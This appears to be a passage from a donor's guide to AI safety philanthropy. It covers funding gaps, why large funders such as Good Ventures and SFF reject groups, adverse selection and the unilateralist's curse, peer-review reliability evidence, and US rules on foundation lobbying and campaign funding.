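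Organizations seeking money have a reason to exaggerate. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* warns funders that applicants are under pressure to pitch themselves aggressively and that it is often very hard to tell how much money an organization can use. Professional grantmakers address this by talking to former colleagues and neutral experts, but few small donors can do the same.

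A group can make its funding gap look larger without lying, by choosing a larger reserve, leaving out a grant it will probably get, or planning to grow faster than it can hire. The AI Policy Institute, which runs polls and public education about AI, spent $1.12 million of its charitable funds in 2025 and had about $1.8 million left when it was raising money for a 2026 budget of $3.87 million. That implies a gap of about $2.1 million before any reserve. At its 2025 rate of spending, however, its remaining money would have lasted 19 months, so the whole gap came from planned growth. If the group had only doubled its spending, it would have been about $440,000 short. The larger budget may have been realistic, but a donor should have asked how many of the new staff the group had already found.

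Some groups admit when they don't need money. In 2024 MIRI dropped a planned fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves. That decision makes its appeal for donations a year later more credible.

A published budget can also understate how much money a group could use well. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that groups that organize the public have been very short of money, and that groups used to scarcity may stop trying ambitious things. Such a group might ask for $50,000 when it could use $200,000 well. But the groups themselves wrote most of the summaries in that post, and nobody had independently verified them.

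A donor can learn a lot from a short email:

- What will you cut if you raise nothing more, and when would you have to decide?
- What would the next $10,000 pay for, and what would the next $500,000 pay for?
- How much did you plan to spend last year, and how much did you spend?
- How much do you have in the bank, and how many months of reserves do you want?
- Which grants are you waiting for, how likely are they, and when will you hear?
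- Have you asked Coefficient for this money, and if so, what did it say?
- At what point would you tell donors to give elsewhere?

Donors should look especially carefully at an organization's expected income this winter. According to KQED, nonprofits are preparing to expand in the hope of receiving some of the new Anthropic wealth. A group may have included that money in its 2027 budget, so a donor should ask how its plans would change if the money doesn't come.

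Someone giving $200 shouldn't take up an hour of a director's time with these questions. They can look for the answers in a group's fundraising posts, its accounts and funders' public lists of grants. Accounts are the most reliable source but the slowest to appear. MIRI's auditors signed its 2025 accounts in July 2026, but the balance sheet stops at December 31 and leaves out the $12.9 million MIRI had received since.

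## Why do large funders turn down AI safety organizations?

If a large funder has firmly refused to support a group, it has no grant to cut in response to a small donor's gift, so the gift probably won't be offset. How long that lasts depends on the reason for the refusal. A funder that had no time to evaluate a group this year may fund it next year, while one that dislikes the group's politics may never fund it.

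Most funding applications fail. The project grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round for AI safety that closed in July 2026 and drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 got money, according to Manifund, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded.

Many groups never get the chance to apply, because none of the five largest funders in Manifund's bulletin takes general applications for AI safety work, although Coefficient has open calls for certain kinds of project. If a group has no grant from any of these funders, the funders' staff may never have looked at it.

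### Eight reasons for saying no

Funders seldom explain individual refusals, but their public statements document at least one case of each reason below. Several come from a November 2024 post in *lukeprog's Quick takes* by Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy.

| Reason | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Low expected impact | Open Philanthropy searched for years for right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risks and found only a few above its funding bar |
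| Possible harm | The company that runs SFF's grant rounds declines grants when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits |
| Reputation | Moskovitz feared that research on digital minds would give people the wrong idea of AI safety |
| The donors' own convictions | Moskovitz no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it did good on balance |
| Political fit | Good Ventures thought it was the wrong funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy |
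| Nationality | Open Philanthropy thought local funders were more appropriate for some policy groups outside the US |
| Conflicts of interest | Some groups may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies or to other grantees |
| Limited attention | Good Ventures left several areas in 2024 because its leaders had too little time for them |

A group may also refuse a funder because of the funder's nationality or a conflict of interest. A European think tank that advises its government on AI, for example, may not want an American billionaire as its main supporter. The Astralis Foundation is an alternative for some of these groups. It funds work in Europe and Asia, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

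Coefficient has tried to reduce one conflict of interest. In October 2026, it announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. That way they won't profit from companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. This may not satisfy a group that objects to Moskovitz and Tuna's early investment in Anthropic.

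### The areas Good Ventures left in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It still planned to increase its total giving, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. It had expanded quickly to spend down its fortune, and its leaders were overextended. They wanted to focus on fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly and had time to engage with.

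The foundation said the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take them on. Good Ventures was then giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so 5% would have been about $30 million.

The statement did not name the areas, but Alexander Berger gave the example of research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. He apologized to the grantees who had lost funding and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. He also said his staff would need a stronger case for any grant that took up Good Ventures' limited time, so he expected the opportunities left for other donors to look better.

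Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, put together a longer list from what he had heard. Besides digital minds, it included:

- building the rationalist community
- the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates
- human genetic engineering and reproductive technology
- politically right-leaning work

The rationalist community, which formed around the discussion website LessWrong, has worried about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone else. Habryka said that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had lost its funding. He said the same of SPARC and ESPR, two summer programs for students, and of groups building the AI safety and rationalist communities in the Czech Republic.

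By his account, a group that did any work in an excluded area could lose support for everything else it did, unless the excluded work was a very small part of its activities. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this. Lightcone was ineligible even though its website and conference venue serve many people who work on AI safety.

### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz answered critics in the online discussion that followed. Many of them concluded that he was worried about public relations, but he thought that explanation was too narrow. Every area he funded also took energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress, and he called these "more finite than capital". He had cut the areas where his conviction was weak and the potential for trouble was greatest.

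His political giving that year made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and kept going. Insect welfare cost little money, but after long thought he still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of funds than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

He expected research on digital minds to be valuable. But he thought it encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He hoped another funder would pay for the research and help explain it to the public.

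Moskovitz's objection to the rationalists was more personal. Many of them try to judge an idea separately from whatever else its author believes. He thought that in practice this brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about one unpopular thing. He did not want to find out again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

He had first tried to screen out individual grants, but he could not tell from a proposal which ones he would later regret. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let its staff choose. He therefore excluded broad areas, knowing this would rule out some good grants.

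One reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent organization, which could then decide for itself to fund controversial work. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. He said, for example, that many people in San Francisco reviled him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. A public clarification had helped only a little.

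A small donor has few of these problems. Someone who gives $5,000 to a digital minds project doesn't have to defend hundreds of other grants, and journalists are unlikely to ask about it. But if the research makes the public take AI safety less seriously, it harms the whole field no matter who funds it. Moskovitz thought more funders would reduce some of the risks some of the time. A donor who wants to fund work he rejected should ask whether he was protecting himself or the field.

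### Did reputation become the test?

Habryka later argued in a podcast that Moskovitz had become much more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his view, a good project that posed little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could still be turned down if the low risk wasn't obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

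He also thought the policy would backfire. Unusual ideas had attracted some of the field's other wealthy donors, including Jaan Tallinn, and he expected dropping those ideas to drive away money and talented people. Moskovitz believed instead that the movement had become less and less appealing to other funders partly because of the areas he was leaving. Neither had evidence that could settle the question.

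Another reader pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had been about areas Good Ventures was keeping. That is hard to explain if the foundation was deciding what to keep based only on reputation, although it may have been trying to avoid future criticism.

Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed less than they appeared to. Moskovitz at first agreed with a comment in which Habryka named reputation as one important factor, but withdrew his agreement when readers took "reputation" to mean only public relations. Habryka replied that he had meant a wider range of downsides. Both accepted that Good Ventures was refusing to fund some work it expected to be beneficial. Habryka had a stake in the argument because his organization had lost its funding.

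### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser wrote his post to correct what he saw as growing misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI grants. He said most guesses he had heard about why it turned down funding opportunities were wrong. Often the staff thought the work was good but that another funder was better placed to support it, or they had other priorities that quarter. They also advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures. In the year before the post, this advice had helped move tens of millions of dollars to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

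At least one outside guess was partly right. A reader noticed that Muehlhauser described recommending right-of-center policy work to "several funders" without saying whether Good Ventures was one of them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of this work, though he said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed. Open Philanthropy had funded a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union in 2021, so it had not always avoided conservative groups.

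Muehlhauser argued that the restriction shouldn't matter much, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-center AI policy work but lacked good proposals to fund. Habryka doubted this and thought Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do such work. He also argued that founders would avoid the area if they knew that the largest funder had little interest in it. If he was right, the lack of funding partly explained the lack of proposals.

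They also disagreed about how much funding other donors could replace. Muehlhauser acknowledged that these donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, but said that the groups often got funded anyway. This can happen if several donors consider each group. If five donors each accept one recommendation in five and decide independently, a group recommended to all of them has a 67% chance of at least one grant. Donors who take the same advice probably don't decide independently, so the actual chance would be lower.

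Habryka estimated that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures, although he conceded that the share might be much lower in AI policy. The overall share has since fallen to around 80% in 2025, according to Coefficient's figures. Habryka's estimate left out money that donors would have given without a recommendation, so the two figures aren't fully comparable.

### What has reopened since

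In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again willing to fund work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. He did not think this changed much in practice, because Open Philanthropy could already direct other donors' money to such projects.

In 2026 Moskovitz also began giving through channels he did not control alone. He joined Tallinn in SFF's main round, the first that SFF had run for more than one funder. His share of its grants was $29.03 million, about equal to the upper limit of the yearly funding that Good Ventures withdrew in its 2024 exits.

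In 2024, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, an earlier attempt to help more donors fund the field. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more funders and regretted the lost time. Two years later, he was giving through SFF and through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, which belongs to an organization that Good Ventures had cut off.

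Moskovitz had planned to increase his funding for Lightcone Commons from roughly $5 million in the first round to $10 million over the first year if it went well. The platform has now decided the first round's grants. It normally charges funders 3% on top of their grants, plus 2% for the evaluators, with lower rates for large funders. A $5 million contribution would therefore bring Lightcone up to $150,000. This money is a fee for a service rather than a donation to LessWrong, but it still supports an organization that Good Ventures had refused to fund.

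| Once excluded or unfunded | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures is open to it, and Macroscopic lists AI welfare as a focus |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Good Ventures considers a wider range than before, case by case |
| Lightcone | It earns fees on grants made through its platform, where Moskovitz is a funder |
| Manifold Markets, a prediction market site | Funders on Lightcone Commons have granted it $275,000 |
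| SPARC, ESPR and the Czech groups | Berger did not mention rationalist community building when he announced the reopening |

As of late 2024, Manifold Markets had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Someone speaking for Manifold in an online discussion guessed that its choice of conference speakers had made it look too risky. Manifold's $275,000 came from the platform's funders collectively, so Moskovitz may not have paid any of it. MIRI is a clearer case, because it has deep roots in the rationalist community and received $10 million from Moskovitz early in 2026.

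A donor who relies on a list of exclusions from 2024 could therefore try to fill a funding gap that has since closed. A donor could also wrongly assume that a gap has closed, because a foundation willing to consider an area may still reject every group in it. Donors can be sure only by asking the group whether it has applied since the reopening and what happened.

Moskovitz's new grants also make funging harder to rule out. A group that Good Ventures won't fund may now get his money through SFF, whose evaluators have a reason to recommend less for groups that have raised money elsewhere. A gift to such a group could free up Moskovitz's money even though Good Ventures has never funded the group.

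### Are the opportunities it passes on really better?

Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety projects it passes on to outside donors are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grant Good Ventures will still make. By that estimate, giving $10,000 to one of these projects does as much good as giving Good Ventures another $20,000 to $50,000 to spend on AI safety.

A gap of this kind is plausible, because if Good Ventures excludes an area, even the strongest project there may still need money.

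The size of the gap is a judgment by Coefficient's staff, since nobody can measure how much a grant reduced the risk from AI. The staff also choose which opportunities to recommend to other donors, so they are comparing some of their best finds with Good Ventures' weakest grant. Projects picked because they look unusually good tend to turn out less good than they looked. Coefficient is also trying to recruit donors, and a high estimate helps it do that.

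Benjamin Todd reached a similar figure after helping to evaluate applications for SFF in 2024. He guessed that groups Good Ventures would not fund, or would fund only partly, had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in that SFF round. Todd was also encouraging people to donate, so the agreement between the two estimates is only modest support.

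New money in 2026 has probably narrowed the gap for groups that SFF likes. SFF gave over $19 million in the 2024 round that Todd worked on, and its main round in 2026 was more than three times as large. But Good Ventures' AI safety spending also grew. If Good Ventures is now making weaker grants, the projects it still excludes could look better by comparison.

The main problem with Coefficient's estimate is that small donors don't see the projects, because Coefficient mainly advises major donors. Someone with $5,000 who picks a group because Good Ventures rejected it can't assume that Coefficient would recommend it.

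### Whom SFF turned down in 2026

Groups that Good Ventures excludes often turn to SFF, but Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's rounds, can refuse to process a grant that SFF's evaluators recommend. SFC is most likely to do this when it believes a grant's risks outweigh its benefits, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026).

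In 2026 SFC asked outside organizations to review 30 to 35 disputed proposals and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Nine took part, and four of them have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Their opinions did not bind SFC, although its early messages wrongly described the panel as able to veto grants.

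The panel knows the field well, but some of its members may compete with the applicants for money or influence. SFC keeps each organization's answers confidential so that members can answer candidly. An applicant therefore can't find out whether a rival objected.

SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund had not gone ahead. Manifund reports that SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. SFC also won't recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The rule about public discussion leaves much more to SFC's judgment than the one about violence, and could exclude some confrontational campaigns.

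SFF can also withdraw a recommendation after announcing it. On October 3, 2026, it did so for John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, because of public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He kept an earlier, smaller grant that SFF had already paid. Moskovitz had given similar reasons for leaving the rationalist community, so a group that loses his support over what its members say can't count on SFF to overlook those statements.

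Other applicants may never reach the evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guaranteed evaluation in its main round only to applicants who had first received a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that any of about 40 people can approve from budgets SFF gives them. More than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. A group unknown to these people may find it hard to get its application evaluated, however good its work is.

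SFC may reject more grant applications in the coming years. If AI development becomes more chaotic, SFC expects more of the proposed projects to carry serious risks, and it plans to consult the panel more often.

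## Is a large funder's rejection evidence against an organization?

Giving to a group that a large funder has refused usually doesn't just replace money the funder would have given, but the group may be worse than the ones the funder chose. If experts take the best opportunities first, the ones left for other donors are worse on average, which is a form of adverse selection. How much worse they are depends on how well the funder judges groups and why it refused these ones.

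### How far a rejection lowers the odds

Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants are good and 70 are bad, and a funder correctly judges 80% of each. It accepts 24 good applicants and 14 bad ones, and rejects 6 good applicants and 56 bad ones. An applicant it rejected on merit therefore has a 6 in 62 chance of being good, or about 10%.

If the funder instead excluded the group under a rule unrelated to quality, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding whole areas in 2024, the chance is still 30%. A donor who can't tell which happened, and thinks the two equally likely, should estimate the chance at about 20%.

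| What the donor knows | Chance that the group is good |
|---|---|
| The funder never assessed it, or excluded it under an unrelated rule | 30% |
| The funder refused it for one of two equally likely reasons, merit or an unrelated rule | 20% |
| The funder rejected it on merit | 10% |
| Two funders, judging independently, both rejected it on merit | 3% |

The last row assumes that the second funder did not rely on the first one's opinion or call the same references. If it did either, its refusal adds less evidence against the organization.

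A donor's own research helps, but perhaps less than they hope. If a donor who judges groups correctly 70% of the time likes a group that the funder rejected on merit, they should raise their estimate of the chance that it is good from 10% to about 20%. If the funder instead excluded the group under an unrelated rule, the same favorable opinion should raise the estimate from 30% to 50%.

These odds can outweigh the advantage of avoiding funging. Suppose $10,000 does 10 units of good at a good group and none at a bad one. Giving $10,000 to a group the funder rejected on merit would then do about 1 unit of good on average. If the funder would do 2 units of good with an extra $10,000, the donor would do more good by giving to one of the funder's grantees, even if the funder then cut its grant to that group by the full $10,000.

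### What the funder may know

A volunteer grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund described some typical refusals, with details changed to protect the applicants, in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. ("Longtermist" grants aim to protect the long-term future and include grants for AI safety.) One academic proposed what looked like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighboring field said it was already common there. Another applicant had received an earlier grant, produced nothing and never explained why. In other cases the grantmaker found serious integrity problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

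A donor reading a public appeal would not have learned any of this. Grantmakers rarely publish their reasons, because some of the information is confidential and public criticism could humiliate applicants or discourage others from applying. Some donors told the fund that they had paid for a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could pay sooner, but in several cases the fund had already turned the project down.

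Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that he had information that made him pessimistic about some groups SFF had funded. He wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices.

A funder's private worries can also be wrong. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund had minor concerns about one applicant and began to investigate, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. The grantmaker later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

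Funders reject many applications without reaching a verdict on the work. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024*, Scott Alexander told unsuccessful applicants that most of the time he didn't have enough money. Sometimes he couldn't find the right person to evaluate a proposal, and he passed on several AI alignment projects that he hadn't been able to assess fully.

### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

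Donors can make bad choices as a group even if none of them is biased. Suppose a project would do 5 units of good, and five donors estimate its value independently, with a typical error of 2 units. Their average estimate will be about right, but the highest of the five will be about 7.3 on average. If the most optimistic donor is the one who gives, that donor will usually have overestimated the project's value. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes it at auctions, where the winner may have paid more than every other potential bidder thought the item was worth.

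A donor who overestimates a harmless project only wastes money. But a combative spokesperson could turn the public against AI safety, and some research could help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If any one donor can pay for such a project, a single mistake is enough to launch it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, then:

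*chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

In one of their examples, the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it, so each potential donor has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With four potential donors, the chance that at least one donates is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

The formula matters more for a donor who pays one person's salary for six months than for one who gives $500 towards a $200,000 budget, because a $500 gift rarely decides whether the project happens.

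### The remedies and their cost

One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for potential donors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Another, for donors who can't talk to each other, is for each to lower their own estimate to allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic. In one version of the model, the only person who could act should go ahead with anything that looks better than neutral, but if four people could act, each should wait until the project looks better than neutral by at least the size of a typical error in their estimates.

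The third remedy is for individuals to follow a group vote or an existing institution, even if they still disagree. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." When a real vote is impractical, a donor can imagine one by asking whether most people who could fund an AI safety project would want it to happen.

Donors who defer to one funder repeat its mistakes. Suppose three funders each misjudge 20% of good groups and 20% of bad ones. If they judge independently, all three will reject a given good group less than 1% of the time, but at least one will accept a given bad group 49% of the time. If two of them copy the first, both figures are 20%. Copying is therefore better when bad projects do serious harm, and independence is better when bad projects only waste money and good ones are rare and valuable.

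Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have often done good. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that history doesn't support the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They add that if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, a push towards acting alone could have helped then without helping in general.

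### How much do expert reviewers agree?

The 10% figure depends on the assumption that a funder is right 80% of the time. If the funder were right only 65% of the time, a group it rejected on merit would have a 19% chance of being good. Nobody can check most AI safety grants against a known right answer, but researchers have measured how often experts in other fields agree with each other.

One of the clearest tests of whether reviewers agree comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzed the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only about 17.5% of the time. The conference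 repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports figures of 50.6% and 14.9%.

In 2014 each committee accepted about 26% of papers overall, so a rejection by one lowered a paper's chance of acceptance by the other by about a third. In the invented example above, a second funder as accurate as the first would accept 38% of all applicants but 26% of those the first had rejected, also a drop of about a third. The 80% assumption therefore looks roughly right for NeurIPS, if the committees' disagreements reflect how often they are wrong.

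Reviewers who agree with each other may not be judging quality. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. When they compared reviewers' scores with later citations, they found no correlation among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores later received more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

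Research on grants shows a similar pattern. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement about their quality. But the NIH had funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing proposals that were already among the best. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, looked at the full range of NIH applications and found a reliability above 0.6, meaning that more than 60% of the variation in scores came from real differences between applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

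A rejection at the first stage is stronger evidence against a group than a rejection after a long investigation, by which point the funder is choosing among applicants that all looked good.

More reviewers would help, but funders would need a lot of them. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, would have taken 8 to 14 reviewers. Specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers did. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for them wouldn't fix the problem.

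Reviewers for some programs agree more closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts who assessed proposals for a group of European research fellowships and training programs.

*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) used the reliability of reviewers' scores to estimate the error rates of an NIH program that funded 18% of applicants. By this estimate, about 40% of the winners did not belong in the true top 18%, while about 9% of the rejected applicants did. A rejection thus halved an applicant's chance of belonging in the top group, from 18% to 9%. The real error rates are probably higher, because the calculation assumes that reviewers' scores measure the right thing, with only random errors.

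AI safety grantmakers may be less reliable than this, since they often judge speculative work whose results nobody will see for years. But they can also interview applicants, call references and watch the same people for a long time, which may make them more reliable. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Coefficient's staff had "plenty of internal disagreement" about which AI grants were good enough to recommend, and that they had never decided by majority vote. Oliver Habryka replied that, until late 2023, staff had told him it would be extraordinary to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. Both accounts can be true, because colleagues may agree about the best proposals and still disagree about those near the funding cutoff.

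### What happened to applicants who were turned down

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists whose NIH applications had fallen just above or just below the funding line. The 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses had been similar beforehand. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

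The comparison covers only scientists who kept applying to the NIH, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by more than ten percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, those who stayed would be stronger on average than the original group. The researchers tested this by removing enough of the weakest winners to equalize the dropout rates, and the near misses still did better. So a narrow rejection seems to have revealed little about a scientist's ability. The study has no bearing on applicants whom reviewers ranked far below the funding cutoff.

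The evidence from AI safety and the communities around it is mostly individual stories. Manifold Markets failed to get into the startup program Y Combinator and an effective altruism program in the Bahamas before Scott Alexander gave it a grant. Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone, but Lightcone later attracted Moskovitz to its new grant platform. But the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker wrote that, among the example refusals listed, perhaps the most common reason was that the applicant's earlier funded work had been mediocre. That is some evidence that those refusals were right, though the fund was judging its own grantees.

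Stories like these are a biased sample. In the worked example, the funder rejects 6 good groups and 56 bad ones. If the good ones later become well known and the bad ones close quietly, people will remember only the six mistakes. A commenter on *Evaluating charities is more like evaluating startups than evaluating bridge-builders* had seen many people do good work after funders turned them down, and concluded that donors shouldn't give a rejection much weight, but didn't say how many others who were turned down had failed.

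Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund and Manifold, thinks a few big successes can outweigh many failures. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them would do a net 600 units of good. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them would do a net 1,000 units of harm, and Chen agreed that careful screening would then matter a lot. He expects the first pattern to be closer to the truth.

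The subject came up again when *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) introduced an AI tool for evaluating grants. Chen guessed that the losses from adverse selection were negligible compared with what the field could gain by growing. Trevor Levin partly agreed, but said he would worry more if the gift was large, the group had existed for a while or the project was risky. Large funders are more likely to have overlooked a small new project, so the lack of a grant is weaker evidence against it.

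### What a donor can ask

The donor should first find out whether the group applied. If it never did, and no funder looked at it informally, the lack of a grant is little evidence of its quality. If it did apply, the donor can ask how far the application got and what the funder wrote. The funder's exact words are more useful than the group's summary, since people prefer to believe that a funder had no money or disliked their politics. Even the exact words may be only polite stock phrases.

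The donor should also ask which other funders turned the group down. Applicants often don't mention earlier refusals, and funders often don't think to ask about them. Three refusals from funders who specialize in the group's kind of work should worry a donor more than ten from foundations that rarely support it.

Finally, the donor can ask the group for permission to contact the funder. Levin suggested that people giving six figures or more check with professional grantmakers, but grantmakers may have less time for someone giving $2,000. A brief answer such as "we liked it, but it was outside our area" would move the estimate in the worked example most of the way from 20% back to 30%. If the funder declines to comment, the estimate should stay near 20%, because grantmakers usually decline to comment on good and bad applicants alike.

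## What can individuals pay for in AI policy that foundations cannot?

US foundations can't legally pay for a congressional campaign, however good the candidate is. When a foundation turns down a research group, it may have seen a weakness that other donors missed, but the lack of foundation money for a campaign is no evidence of a weakness. An individual's donation to a campaign also can't lead a foundation to cut its own grant, because there is no grant to cut. Similar restrictions apply to some lobbying, which in tax law means trying to influence what a legislature does.

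### What US law allows

A private foundation owes tax on most money it spends on lobbying or on influencing a particular election, according to *Private foundation taxable expenditures* by the IRS, the US tax agency. The foundation also owes tax on a grant to a 501(c)(4) group unless it supervises how the group uses the money.

Other payers face fewer restrictions. In the table below, a public charity is a 501(c)(3) that isn't a private foundation, usually because it has many supporters. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

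| Who pays | Lobbying on a bill | Helping a candidate win | Can donors deduct gifts to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | No, but it can give general support to charities that lobby | No | Yes |
| Public charity | Yes, up to a limit | No | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund | Only within the limits of the charity that holds it | No | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) group | Yes, without limit | Yes, if this isn't its main activity | No |
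| Super PAC | Rarely, since it exists to influence elections | Yes, without limit, but independently of the candidate | No |
| Individual | Yes, without limit | Up to $3,500 per election directly, and any amount through a super PAC | Does not apply |

Charities are banned from campaigning, while other tax-exempt groups face looser rules, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). The IRS says a 501(c)(4) can make lobbying its only activity. It can also campaign as long as that isn't its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Most people take this to mean that campaigning must make up less than half of its spending.

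Foundations can still pay for a lot of policy work. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* lets a foundation contribute to a charity's general budget even if the charity later uses the money to lobby. The foundation only has to avoid earmarking, which the IRS (2004) defined in a letter to a charity as an oral or written agreement to use a grant for lobbying. According to the letter, the restrictions also don't cover attempts to influence executive-branch regulations. Since the executive branch sets most export controls on AI chips, a foundation can pay a group to press officials for stricter ones.

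A foundation can even fund a specific project that includes lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* caps each grant at the project's non-lobbying budget. Suppose a charity plans a $100,000 project on an AI bill, including $30,000 for lobbying. One foundation can give $70,000. Foundations don't have to take account of each other's grants, so another can give the remaining $30,000. Together they pay for the whole project, including the lobbying, and neither owes tax.

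A small donor who supports a charity's policy work is usually funding something a foundation could also fund. The charity's lobbying limit applies no matter whose money it spends. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes a test, which most charities can choose, that lets a charity with a $1 million budget spend $175,000 on lobbying. The limit is capped at $1 million, so a charity that spends $40 million a year can spend at most 2.5% of that on lobbying. To lobby more, it needs a separate 501(c)(4), and donors have to give to that group instead.

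Public charities hold donor-advised funds, so these funds can't pay for campaigns either. The IRS letter says that community foundations, which often hold such funds, can earmark grants for lobbying if they count the money towards their own lobbying limits. But most donor-advised funds give little to 501(c)(4) groups, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post urging AI safety donors to fund advocacy instead of research.

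### What the lost tax deduction costs

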